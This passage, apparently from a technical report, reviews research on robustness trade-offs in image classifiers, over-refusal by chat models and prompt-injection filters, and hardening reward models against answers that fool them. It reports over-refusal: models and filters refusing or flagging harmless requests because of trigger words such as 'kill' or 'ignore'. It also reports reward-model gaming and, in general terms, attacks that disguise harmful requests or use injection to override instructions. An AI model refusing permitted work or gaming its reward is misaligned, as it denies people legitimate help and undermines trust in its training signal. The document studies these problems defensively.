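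The equation allows both errors to be zero, so none of this proves that a trade-off is inevitable. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the same range of weights raised robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because digits are easier to classify.

### If the classes are far apart

In the striped example, inputs with different labels are very close together. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether the same is true of real images. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, while the standard attack can change each pixel by at most 0.031. After they set aside a few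 duplicated or very noisy images, the smallest distance in all four datasets tested was at least three times the size of the attack.

If classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and also resist every change smaller than r. It only has to choose the class nearest to the input. An unaltered cat picture is at distance 0 from the cat class and at least 2r from every other class. After a change smaller than r, it is still less than r from the cat class and more than r from the others, so the classifier still labels it a cat.

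Yang and colleagues argue that this removes the basis for applying the Tsipras bound to images. The bell curves in the invented problem overlap, so its classes are not separated. The bound also holds only if the attack is at least as large as the distance between the centres of the two classes, whereas real attacks are small compared with the distances between images.

The theorem by Yang and colleagues shows that a good classifier exists, but not that anyone can find it. The classifier in the proof measures the distance to every possible cat picture, and a developer has only a sample. Large distances between sampled images are also weak evidence about the whole range of possible cat and dog pictures. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and two unrelated photographs will nearly always differ a lot in at least one of them, whatever they show. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their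 measurements don't guarantee perfect accuracy on new images.

They then looked for the fault in the training methods. An adversarially trained classifier got 99.8% of its CIFAR-10 training images right but only 83.5% of new ones. Under attack the gap was much larger, with about 93% of training images right and 44% of new ones. Much of the resistance the network had learned on its training images did not carry over to others.

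Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, is a standard remedy for this. With one robust training method, dropout cut the loss of clean accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 3.5 percentage points to 1.5, and robust accuracy rose as well. On CIFAR-10, the loss fell only from 9.9 points to 8.4, and robust accuracy fell slightly. Better training therefore recovers some of the lost accuracy, but these experiments don't show that it can recover all of it.

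### Too little data

Extra training examples can make a model worse even when their labels are correct. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed this for linear models in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, in a setting where a perfectly accurate and robust model exists.

Suppose the right answer is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃, where θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0. The only training example has x₁ = x₂ = 0, so it contains no information about θ₁ or θ₂. The learning method uses the smallest weights that fit the data, so it sets both to 0. The first is wrong by 1 and the second is right. If we add an example with x₁ = x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0, correctly labelled 1, the smallest values of θ₁ and θ₂ that fit are a half each, so both are now wrong by a half.

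Whether this is an improvement depends on the data. If x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated, with average squares of 1 and 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. The new example was correct, but the method split the weight between the two inputs when only x₁ should have had any, and the misplaced weight adds more error because x₂ varies more. With enough examples in other directions, the method would find the true weights and the added error would disappear.

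The remedy that Raghunathan and colleagues studied, *robust self-training*, uses images that nobody has labelled. It has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large number of other images.
3. Run adversarial training on both sets.

The ordinary classifier is accurate on unaltered images, so its labels keep the hardened classifier from losing accuracy on those images. For linear models without noise, and with unlimited unlabelled data, the team proved that this method never increases the error on clean inputs and that attacks do not raise that error. Neural networks don't meet those conditions, so the team also tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images.

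| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with unlabelled images | 89.7% | 63.1% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |

The extra unlabelled images improved both clean and robust accuracy, so the trade-off between them is not fixed. The images also helped the ordinary classifier, so the fairest comparison is between classifiers trained on the same images. On that basis, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 4.6 points with the unlabelled images and by 7.9 points without them. Too little data explains part of the loss, and possibly most of it.

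If a shortage of training data fully explained the lost accuracy, the loss should shrink towards zero as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found that it shrank on CIFAR-10 as they added labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues had earlier found nearly the opposite. With very few images, adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy, especially on handwritten digits, and the loss appeared only as the training set grew.

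Both patterns could be parts of one curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and colleagues that, for weak attacks in a simplified setting, the accuracy loss first grows with more data and then falls to zero. For attacks strong enough to change the correct answer, the loss remains even with unlimited data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the problem to limited data, arguing that robust classifiers exist but that developers struggle to train ones that work on new images.

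### What current classifiers lose

In the early results that Zhang and colleagues collected, the best-known adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier was 87.3% accurate on clean images and 47.0% accurate under attack. A comparable network with ordinary training reached about 95% on clean images. Later classifiers do much better on both measures. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests them with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, but doesn't show how accurate the same networks would have been without hardening.

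*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) supplies the missing comparison with ordinary training for 186 hardened models. The table below gives the average accuracy loss only for models where the same network has a published accuracy under ordinary training. Bunzel also reports averages that use a related network as the baseline when no such figure exists, but these are less reliable. For example, the baseline for one CIFAR-100 model is 95.34%, the same figure he uses for that network on the much easier CIFAR-10.

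| Test and largest change | Average loss of clean accuracy | Most robust model: clean accuracy | Most robust model: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps per pixel | 7.9 points | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 steps per pixel | 14.0 points | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, 4 steps per pixel | 8.5 points | 78.8% | 62.1% |

CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger ones in 1,000 classes. The losses are averages over several years of work, and newer models tend to lose less accuracy. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of hardened models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. The best ordinary ImageNet model reaches 91.0%, but the gap reflects differences in design and training data as well as the effect of hardening.

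When Bunzel wrote, the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024, and later papers still treat the loss of accuracy as unsolved. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares its method with nine earlier attempts to improve the trade-off, scoring each by the average of clean and robust accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports better resistance to attack but a modest loss of clean accuracy, which it describes as common. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (October 2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle.

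If every mistake does equal harm, hardening reduces the total number of mistakes only when the attacked share of inputs is greater than

c / (c + g),

where c is the loss of clean accuracy and g is the gain in robust accuracy. For the adversarially trained classifier in the Raghunathan experiment, c is 7.9 points and g is 45, so attackers would have to alter about 15% of all inputs. With unlabelled images for both classifiers, the figure drops to about 7%. Few systems face attacks that often. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about self-driving cars, which mostly meet ordinary street signs, and warn that designers may give up on robustness if it makes a system worse at reading them. If a successful attack does a hundred times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, the 15% falls to less than 0.2%.

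### From pixels to free text

Changing an image's pixels can make its original label wrong, even when the change stays within the limit set for attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people altered images that had fooled their best classifier, and estimated from the answers that about 10% of attacked images no longer fitted their labels. For example, people no longer agreed that one picture showed a horse. Human accuracy on the attacked images therefore levels off at around 90%, close to the ceiling that the team's scaling laws predicted for classifiers. This weakens Raghunathan and colleagues' argument that a classifier with no trade-off between accuracy and robustness must exist because people are both accurate and robust.

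Free text has no comparable limit. Someone attacking a safety classifier can replace every word of a request, translate it, turn it into a story or spread it over several messages, as long as the answer remains useful. Yang and colleagues themselves warned that limits on pixel distance cover a small part of the possible attacks. A classifier might resist every synonym swap and still fail on a request written in a simple code, so its robust accuracy against the first attack is a poor guide to its robust accuracy against the second.

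The argument from separated classes also applies poorly to classifying requests as harmful or harmless. A harmful request and a harmless one can have identical wording and differ only in who is asking and why. Schwarz's matched pairs of harmful and legitimate requests are a practical example of classes that are close together.

The Tsipras mechanism seems to carry over better. Words such as "toxin" or "exploit" are weak clues to harm individually, but together they may identify most harmful requests in ordinary traffic. An attacker can remove them all, as Anthropic's testers did when they called reagents food flavourings. A classifier hardened against this has to depend more on what the answer would enable someone to do, which is harder to judge, so it may lose some accuracy on ordinary requests. The comparison is imperfect because the attacker in the invented problem can reverse the weak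 clues without making the attack less useful, whereas someone who disguises a real request too thoroughly may get an answer about food instead of the information they wanted.

Hardening can also improve clean accuracy if the attacks resemble variation already found in ordinary inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues trained classifiers against rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts. Clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%, and to 95.8% with unlabelled images. Honest users often misspell and paraphrase, so training a text classifier on misspellings and paraphrases may leave clean accuracy unchanged or even improve it. That would fit the gains that Tamber and colleagues found. Elaborate disguises are rarer in honest requests, so training on them is less likely to help clean accuracy.

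The amount of hardening also matters. Image researchers usually alter every training example, but attacks made up only about 11% of the injury filter's final training set. This may be one reason the filter's performance on ordinary inputs didn't suffer.

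## How language filters and chat models learn to refuse harmless requests

The mix of attacks and ordinary examples matters for single words as well as for the whole training set. If most of the examples containing a certain word are attacks, a filter can do well in training by treating the word itself as a sign of an attack. It will then block people who use the word innocently. Chat models that learn to refuse harmful requests go wrong in much the same way and also refuse harmless ones, which is called *over-refusal*.

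### When a word becomes the signal

A programmer who asks how to kill a process wants to stop a program that is running on a computer. Suppose a simple filter judges requests by their words, and its training set has 20 harmful and 20 harmless examples containing "kill". Suppose also that "process" is half as common in harmful examples as in harmless ones. If the filter treats the two words as independent evidence, its estimate for the programmer's request is

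odds of harm = (harmful examples with "kill" / harmless examples with "kill") × ½.

| Training set | Harmful examples with "kill" | Harmless examples with "kill" | Estimated chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before hardening | 20 | 20 | 33% |
| With 200 attacks added | 220 | 20 | 85% |
| With 200 harmless examples added as well | 220 | 220 | 33% |

Although every label in these training sets is correct, the filter overestimates the probability that a message containing "kill" is a threat, because the developer collected attacks containing the word without collecting a matching set of harmless uses. Adding the harmless uses corrects the estimate but also lowers the score of every real threat that contains "kill", so the filter then has to rely on other features to recognise threats. A neural network can learn that "kill" means something different when "process" follows it, but 20 harmless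 examples do little to teach it this.

Filters for prompt injection can mistake harmless questions for attacks. In prompt injection, attackers plant instructions to hijack an agent, often telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) examined these filters and found that ProtectAIv2, a leading open one, flagged a user's question about whether they could ignore a warning in their code. The filter's internal weights showed that it had relied very heavily on the word "ignore".

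In chat models, refusal spreads from harmful requests to similar harmless ones during training. A training step that makes the model more likely to refuse a harmful request x also changes its response to another request x′. According to Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, the change is roughly

change in P(refusal given x′) ∝ K(x′, x),

where K is large if training on either request would change the model's weights in similar directions. They measured K for small samples of harmful requests, harmless look-alikes and ordinary requests. It was high between harmful requests and their look-alikes, and training did not reduce it.

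Lu and colleagues then fine-tuned three small open models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The two larger models gave safe responses to more than 90% of harmful requests, but the refusal rate for harmless requests that resembled harmful ones rose above 20%. The smallest model also refused some ordinary requests, with a probability that reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training. One such request was to describe how a hurricane forms.

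### How researchers measure over-refusal

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that share vocabulary with harmful ones. They cover ten categories, with 25 questions each, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, violence in video games and historical events. The test also includes 200 unsafe counterparts, such as a question about killing a person instead of a Python process, because a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The researchers read all the answers themselves and separated full refusals from partial ones.

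| Model in 2023 | Harmless questions fully refused | Harmless questions partly refused | Unsafe questions fully refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B with its original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 70B without it | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% |

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that used violent words in a safe context, such as a computer game, and partly refused the other. Mistral 7B refused almost nothing, but it declined to explain why black beans should never be president. Its stated reason was that this would mock "the idea of a legume being president".

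Röttger and colleagues blame these refusals on "lexical overfitting", meaning the models are too sensitive to certain words. The Llama 2 model refused far more harmless questions than the Mistral model, even though it was ten times the size and generally more capable. The team suspects that words like "killing" appeared mostly in unsafe contexts in Llama 2's safety training, but Meta has not published the data.

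In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the writing of such prompts. An open model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful requests in ten categories, then rewrote each as five prompts that should be harmless but look suspicious. Three other models judged the results, and the team kept the 80,000 prompts that a majority considered safe. The team also selected a hard set of about 1,300 prompts that at least three leading models had refused, and added 600 harmful prompts as a check.

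Among 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more hard harmless ones (the rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings). Claude 3 Opus refused 91% of the hard harmless prompts, while Mistral Large refused 9.7%. Over successive releases of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the refusal rate on these prompts fell from 57.4% to 12.7%, but the last release refused only 62% of the harmful prompts.

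Cui and colleagues tested more directly whether making a given model safer causes over-refusal, which a correlation between different companies' models can't prove. They gave the same models a system prompt that asked them to be safe as well as helpful. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate then rose by about 35 percentage points on harmful prompts and 55 points on harmless ones. Mistral Large's rose by about 20 and 10 points. For each extra point of harmful prompts refused, GPT-3.5 Turbo's increase on harmless prompts was about three times Mistral Large's.

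Li and Liu built a test set called NotInject for injection filters. They compared word frequencies in attacks and ordinary text to find 113 words typical of attacks. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of those words, and checked every sentence by hand.

| Filter in 2024 | NotInject sentences flagged | Other harmless texts flagged | Attacks caught |
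|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o, asked to judge | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |

PromptGuard caught nearly all the attacks because it flagged nearly everything. Llama Guard 3 flagged very little, so its excellent NotInject score is weak evidence that it could tell an attack from a harmless sentence.

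### What models and filters refused in 2026

Current models answer almost everything in XSTest. In August 2026, Jordan gave six commercial models 7,664 prompts from public test sets and had two other models judge each answer (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026). The sets included FalseReject, which has 1,187 harmless, human-annotated test prompts in 46 categories (*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, 2026), and HarmBench, which consists of harmful requests.

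| Model | XSTest refused | OR-Bench hard set refused | FalseReject refused | HarmBench refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, model's own refusals | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 59.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, with classifier blocks | 1.6% | 23.6% | 28.7% | 94.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 94.2% |
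| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 82.2% |

Opus 5 has two rows because a separate safety classifier blocked many prompts before the model had finished, or even started, its answer. On the OR-Bench hard set, the classifier accounted for almost three quarters of the refusals. Most refusals had moved from the model to the classifier, so counting only those Opus 5 wrote would make over-refusal seem nearly gone. The other providers blocked far fewer prompts, and their rows exclude those blocks.

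Models that refuse more harmful prompts still tend to refuse more harmless ones. With Opus 5's blocks included, the rank correlation between the six models' refusals on HarmBench and on the OR-Bench hard set is again 0.89, though six models are too few to put much weight on the exact figure. Gemini 3 Flash is the most encouraging case, since it refused 82% of the harmful prompts and only 7% of the hard harmless ones.

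The XSTest scores are near-perfect partly because the test is old. Cui and colleagues already considered it too easy for the best models of 2024, and researchers have since used its questions as training data. To address this, *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduced a larger set of 580 prompts and a second test with multi-turn conversations.

Newer filters also do much better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard flagged none of the sentences with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three. The rate rose from 0.9% to 2.7% for WildGuard and from 1.8% to 10.6% for Granite. The rise with each added word suggests that these filters still react to vocabulary, though far less than the filters of 2024 did. ShieldGemma and the paper's own filter, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none of the sentences. As Llama Guard 3 showed, a filter can get this result because it doesn't detect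 injection at all, so these rates need to be read alongside the share of attacks each filter catches.

### Hardening the chat model itself

A developer can also harden the chat model instead of relying on a filter around it. *Circuit breakers*, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, introduced, disrupt the model's internal activations when it begins to produce something harmful. Training uses one set of harmful texts and one of ordinary conversations. If h is the original model's activations and h′ the new model's, training minimises

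a × max(0, cos(h, h′)) on harmful text + b × ‖h − h′‖ on ordinary text.

The first term is zero once the new activations are at right angles to the old ones, so the model can no longer continue the harmful text coherently. The second term keeps ordinary conversations as they were. During training, a falls by half while b rises from zero to the same value. The first term can also disrupt harmless requests that produce activations similar to those of harmful ones.

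Zou and colleagues checked for needless refusals with 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Hardened models sometimes produce gibberish instead of a refusal, so the team counted improbable text as well as refusal phrases.

| Model | Real harmless requests refused | Attacks that succeeded, average of ten tests | Conversation score, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
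| Mistral 7B | 2.0% | 76.7% | 7.60 |
| Mistral 7B, adversarial training | 10.6% | 31.7% | 6.00 |
| Mistral 7B, circuit breakers | 3.4% | 9.8% | 7.53 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2% | 38.1% | 8.05 |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 6.2% | 3.8% | 8.00 |

Circuit breakers barely affected general ability, but with them Llama 3 refused 31 of 500 requests, up from 11. The adversarially trained version of Mistral did worse on every measure. It had also been fine-tuned differently, so adversarial training may not account for the whole difference.

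Later work was less favourable to circuit breakers. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) concluded that the original tests may have overestimated how well circuit breakers resist attacks. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) found that models with circuit breakers often gave answers unrelated to the question. Counting refusals would miss such answers if they were fluent, even though they don't help the user.

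*Latent adversarial training* attacks the model's activations, rather than the text, during training. For each harmful request, a program searches for a small change to the activations that makes a harmful answer more likely, and the model is then trained to refuse despite the change. This means the developer doesn't have to guess what wording an attacker will use. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) combined this method with ordinary refusal training. On Llama 3 8B, the success rate of the most effective of six attacks fell from 49% to 7%. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of the harmful ones, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Refusal training alone left the MMLU score unchanged but gave less protection against the attacks.

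*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that, on a harder test, Llama 3 8B had over-refusal rates of 39.5% after refusal training, 28.5% after latent adversarial training and 16.5% with circuit breakers. These rates include indirect refusals as well as direct ones. Latent adversarial training therefore appears to add almost no refusals on one set of harmless prompts but many on another. Both newer methods produced fewer over-refusals than plain refusal training. This suggests that a model trained on its internal activations is less likely to refuse a request because of suspicious words than one trained on refusals.

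### Adding harmless examples near the boundary

The most direct remedy is the one in the "kill" example, which is to collect harmless uses of the words that set off false alarms. Li and Liu did this in four steps:

1. Train a filter on ordinary texts and attacks.
2. Give it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token is an attack, so any that the filter flags is one it has learned to distrust.
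3. Have GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing random combinations of the flagged tokens.
4. Add these to the training data and train a new filter from scratch.

| Training data | NotInject sentences flagged | Other harmless texts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic set | 24.8% | 21.5% | 70.2% |
| With extra attacks added | 35.7% | 18.6% | 76.0% |
| With 1,000 harmless sentences as well | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

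The second row shows the effect of 435 examples that Li and Liu added, mostly to cover attacks hidden in formats such as emails and spreadsheets. These examples made up about 0.6% of the final training set but raised the false alarm rate on NotInject by 11 percentage points. Adding the harmless sentences then brought the rate below its original level, and the filter caught slightly more attacks than before.

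Retraining from scratch was important, because when Li and Liu only continued training the existing filter on the new sentences, it still flagged 32% of the NotInject sentences. A standard technique for discouraging shortcuts cut false alarms about as well as the full method, but the filter then caught only 65.5% of attacks. The gain on NotInject probably overstates the method's benefit, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the test sentences and the new training sentences from the same instructions. The smaller gain on other harmless texts is better evidence.

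Lu and colleagues adapted the idea to chat models. Before refusal training, they added a stage that uses 500 harmful requests and 250 harmless requests from XSTest that look similar to harmful ones. This stage adjusts roughly the first half of the network so that the two groups produce different activations, giving the most weight to the pairs that are most alike. Refusal training on harmful requests should then affect the harmless look-alikes less. The table compares this method with ordinary refusal training and with adding the look-alikes to the ordinary training data.

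| Model and training | OR-Bench hard set refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary | 66% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, look-alikes added | 47% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, contrast stage | 29% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary | 41% | 93% |
| Llama 3 8B, look-alikes added | 41% | 91% |
| Llama 3 8B, contrast stage | 15% | 91% |

The contrast stage cut refusals by roughly half or more and lowered safety by one or two points. Llama 3 also lost some general ability. Its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 56% to 51%, and a judging model preferred its answers to the ordinary version's only 46% of the time. The harmful prompts came from fixed sets, so the safety figures don't measure how well the models would resist someone who searched for their weaknesses. Moving harmless and harmful requests apart could conceivably help an attacker by providing a clearer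 target to imitate.

A developer can also use rewards to train a model against over-refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) scores each response to a harmless prompt with the average of two grades, one for helpfulness and one from a model that checks whether the response is a refusal. This method needs a reliable list of harmless prompts, but no ideal answers for the model to copy.

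### Realistic training data, and reasoning first

Training data should also resemble what users send. Zou and colleagues say that circuit breakers generally work better when both the harmful and the ordinary examples match the intended use, though they did not measure the gain separately. Sheshadri and colleagues found that penalising changes from the original model's predictions on ordinary conversations generally preserved its behaviour better than mixing those conversations into training. The 99.8% figure for Llama 3 came from a model trained with this penalty.

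Realistic training data is not enough on its own, because it contains few borderline requests. In a random sample of conversations, few people ask how to kill a process, and even fewer ask which poisons are dangerous to dogs. Li and Liu's filter flagged a quarter of NotInject, although its training data contained about four harmless texts for every attack. Lu and colleagues included 20 ordinary instructions for every refusal and still got heavy over-refusal. A developer needs ordinary traffic to keep the overall false-alarm rate low, and deliberately chosen examples to teach the boundary between harmless and harmful requests.

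Reasoning before refusing addresses needless refusals when the model answers rather than during training. The model first works out what the user wants and what an answer would enable, then decides whether to refuse. In the programmer's case, this gives the model a chance to take the word "process" into account instead of refusing because of the word "kill". *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) notes that the FalseReject project studies this approach.

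The best figures come from the judges that Cui and colleagues used to build OR-Bench. A 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned to label prompts directly, performed about 90% as well as human experts. A panel of three larger models that explained their reasoning before voting reached more than 98%. Cui and colleagues credit the improvement mostly to reasoning and to agreement between models, but the panel's models were also much stronger, so it is unclear how much reasoning contributed. The panel was more permissive than the experts. It rejected 4% of safe prompts, compared with their 5.3%, but accepted 16% of harmful ones, compared with their 8%.

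### From benchmark rates to users' rates

These percentages don't measure how often ordinary users are refused. The OR-Bench hard set consists entirely of prompts that several leading models had already refused, so those models were bound to score badly on it. Newer models may appear to have improved partly because the prompts were chosen for being refused by older ones. Cui and colleagues recommend the full set of 80,000 prompts as a better guide to normal use, and note that random samples of natural prompts produce very few refusals.

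If b is the share of a user's harmless requests that resemble the benchmark, r the refusal rate on the benchmark and s the rate on everything else, then

overall refusal rate = b × r + (1 − b) × s.

Opus 5 refused 23.6% of the harmless requests in the OR-Bench hard set. If one in 200 harmless requests is like these, they add about 0.12 percentage points to the overall rate of false refusals. For a security researcher who makes such requests half the time, they add almost 12 points.

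There is no fixed ratio between a model's refusal rate on borderline test prompts and its refusal rate on real requests. Llama 3 8B refused 69% of the OR-Bench hard set but only 2.2% of real requests from WildChat, a ratio of about 31. Claude 3 Opus refused 91% and 20.6%, a ratio of less than five. A low refusal rate on routine tasks doesn't reliably predict a low rate on borderline ones either. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two defences that refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding questions but raised refusals on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage points.

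The way researchers count refusals can also change the result. Many studies search for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which once led Röttger and colleagues' automatic check to classify GPT-4's condolences about a dead hamster as a refusal. Over all of Jordan's prompts, phrase searching gave refusal rates of 32.8% for GPT-5 mini and 7.0% for Opus 5, while the judging models found 20.9% and 11.5%. The gap between the two models was therefore 25.8 percentage points by phrase searching, but 9.4 points according to the judging models.

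Most benchmarks also test each question only once, in one wording. Jordan gave the same models the refused prompts, excluding the harmful ones, four more times. Only 2% to 15% of those prompts got a mixture of answers and refusals, so repeating a question rarely helps. Rewording it might, but *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* points out that the standard tests can't detect when a model accepts one version of a question and rejects another with the same meaning.

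A low refusal rate is good only if the model still refuses what it should. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on 141 biology prompts, therefore adds 15 prompts that a model should refuse at least 95% of the time.

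## What hardening costs a reward model

A reward model doesn't refuse requests, and its mistakes reach users only through the language model trained on its scores. Training makes bad answers with high scores (false positives) more common and good answers with low scores (false negatives) rarer. Users can complain about a refusal, but they are unlikely to notice that the language model has stopped giving a good answer.

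A developer can make a safety classifier stricter by lowering its threshold, but a reward model has no threshold. Subtracting two points from the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't affect training, because training depends on how the answers compare. Hardening does harm only when it changes that comparison, for example by making the model rank a dull answer above a better but unusual one.

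The usual test of clean accuracy is RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 pairs of answers in which one answer is known to be better. A reward model gets a pair right if it gives the better answer the higher score, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The pairs cover ordinary chat, harder chat questions where the answers differ subtly, safety, and reasoning (mathematics and code).

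### Training on answers that fool the model

To find answers that fool the target reward model, Bukharin and colleagues gave their attacking model a reward of

s₁ − λs₂ if s₁ > T, and s₁ − C otherwise.

Here s₁ is the target's score and s₂ is another reward model's score. T is the target's average score for ordinary answers to the same prompt, so an attack has to score above that average. The team tried values of λ from 8 to 12, which make a low s₂ matter far more than a high s₁. The constant C ensures that an answer with s₁ below T always gets a lower reward than one with s₁ above T.

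Human judges agreed that the attack had worked in 79% to 100% of the cases they checked, depending on which of three leading reward models it targeted. Hardening labels every attack as the worse answer, so some labels are probably wrong.

Hardening barely changed ordinary accuracy. The RewardBench score rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, which could be chance on a test of this size. The main benefit was more stable training. With the hardened reward model, the language model stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps of reinforcement learning, though its best quality was only slightly higher. A developer who knew exactly when to stop training would therefore gain little, but that moment is hard to spot because the reward keeps rising after quality has begun to fall.

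Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the language model worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfits to the attacks because they are too similar.

The method also triples the computation needed for training. An ordinary training run took 224 hours of A100 processor time, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the language model. Each round of hardening adds 192 hours to train the attacking model and 32 to retrain the reward model, so two rounds bring the total to 672. The extra training happens only once, and the hardened reward model takes no more computation to run than an ordinary one.

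### Removing misleading cues from the data

Many errors in reward models come from cues such as length. If 80% of the preferred answers in the training data are longer than the rejected ones, a reward model can get 80% of the pairs right by counting words, without taking the question into account. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, broke the link between such cues and the labels by borrowing answers from other prompts:

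1. Take a prompt with its preferred and rejected answers, and add the answers to two other prompts chosen at random.
2. Pair each answer to the prompt with borrowed ones, and mark the borrowed answer as rejected.
3. Pair borrowed answers with each other, and mark these pairs as ties.
4. Score a random half of the new pairs with an ordinary reward model, and keep those where its estimated probability is off by at least 0.2.
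5. Train a new reward model on the original pairs and the ones kept.

In the enlarged training set, a long answer full of bold type wins for its own prompt but loses or ties for others, so length and bold type predict the winner much less well. The set grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million, so training the reward model takes about 3.4 times as much computation.

Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, although accuracy on reasoning fell by four points. The language model trained with the new reward model had a length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 of 52.5%, compared with 33.5% for one trained with the ordinary reward model. Without the correction, the win rate rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%, so most of the corrected improvement came from giving answers that were 29% shorter while winning about as often.

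Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, trained a reward model to give an answer y and a paraphrase y′ similar scores. Their method minimises the average of

( s(x, y) − r )² + α( s(x, y) − s(x, y′) )²,

where r is the human rating and α is 10. The penalty on differences between paraphrases would be zero for a model that gave every answer the same score, so a large α may also blur real differences in quality. The method needs a paraphrase of every training answer, which the team got from a 70-billion-parameter model, and it scores two texts instead of one. That should roughly double the work of training the reward model.

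The table shows accuracy on RewardBench before and after each kind of hardening. The three teams used different models and data, so accuracies are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial pairs (Bukharin) | 97.2% → 96.1% | 61.2% → 64.0% | 85.4% → 85.1% | 89.4% → 90.7% |
| Borrowed answers (Liu) | 97.8% → 96.5% | 51.5% → 65.6% | 78.5% → 83.9% | 94.6% → 90.6% |
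| Paraphrase penalty (Wu) | 93.6% → 90.5% | 70.6% → 66.4% | 84.6% → 78.9% | 86.6% → 84.9% |

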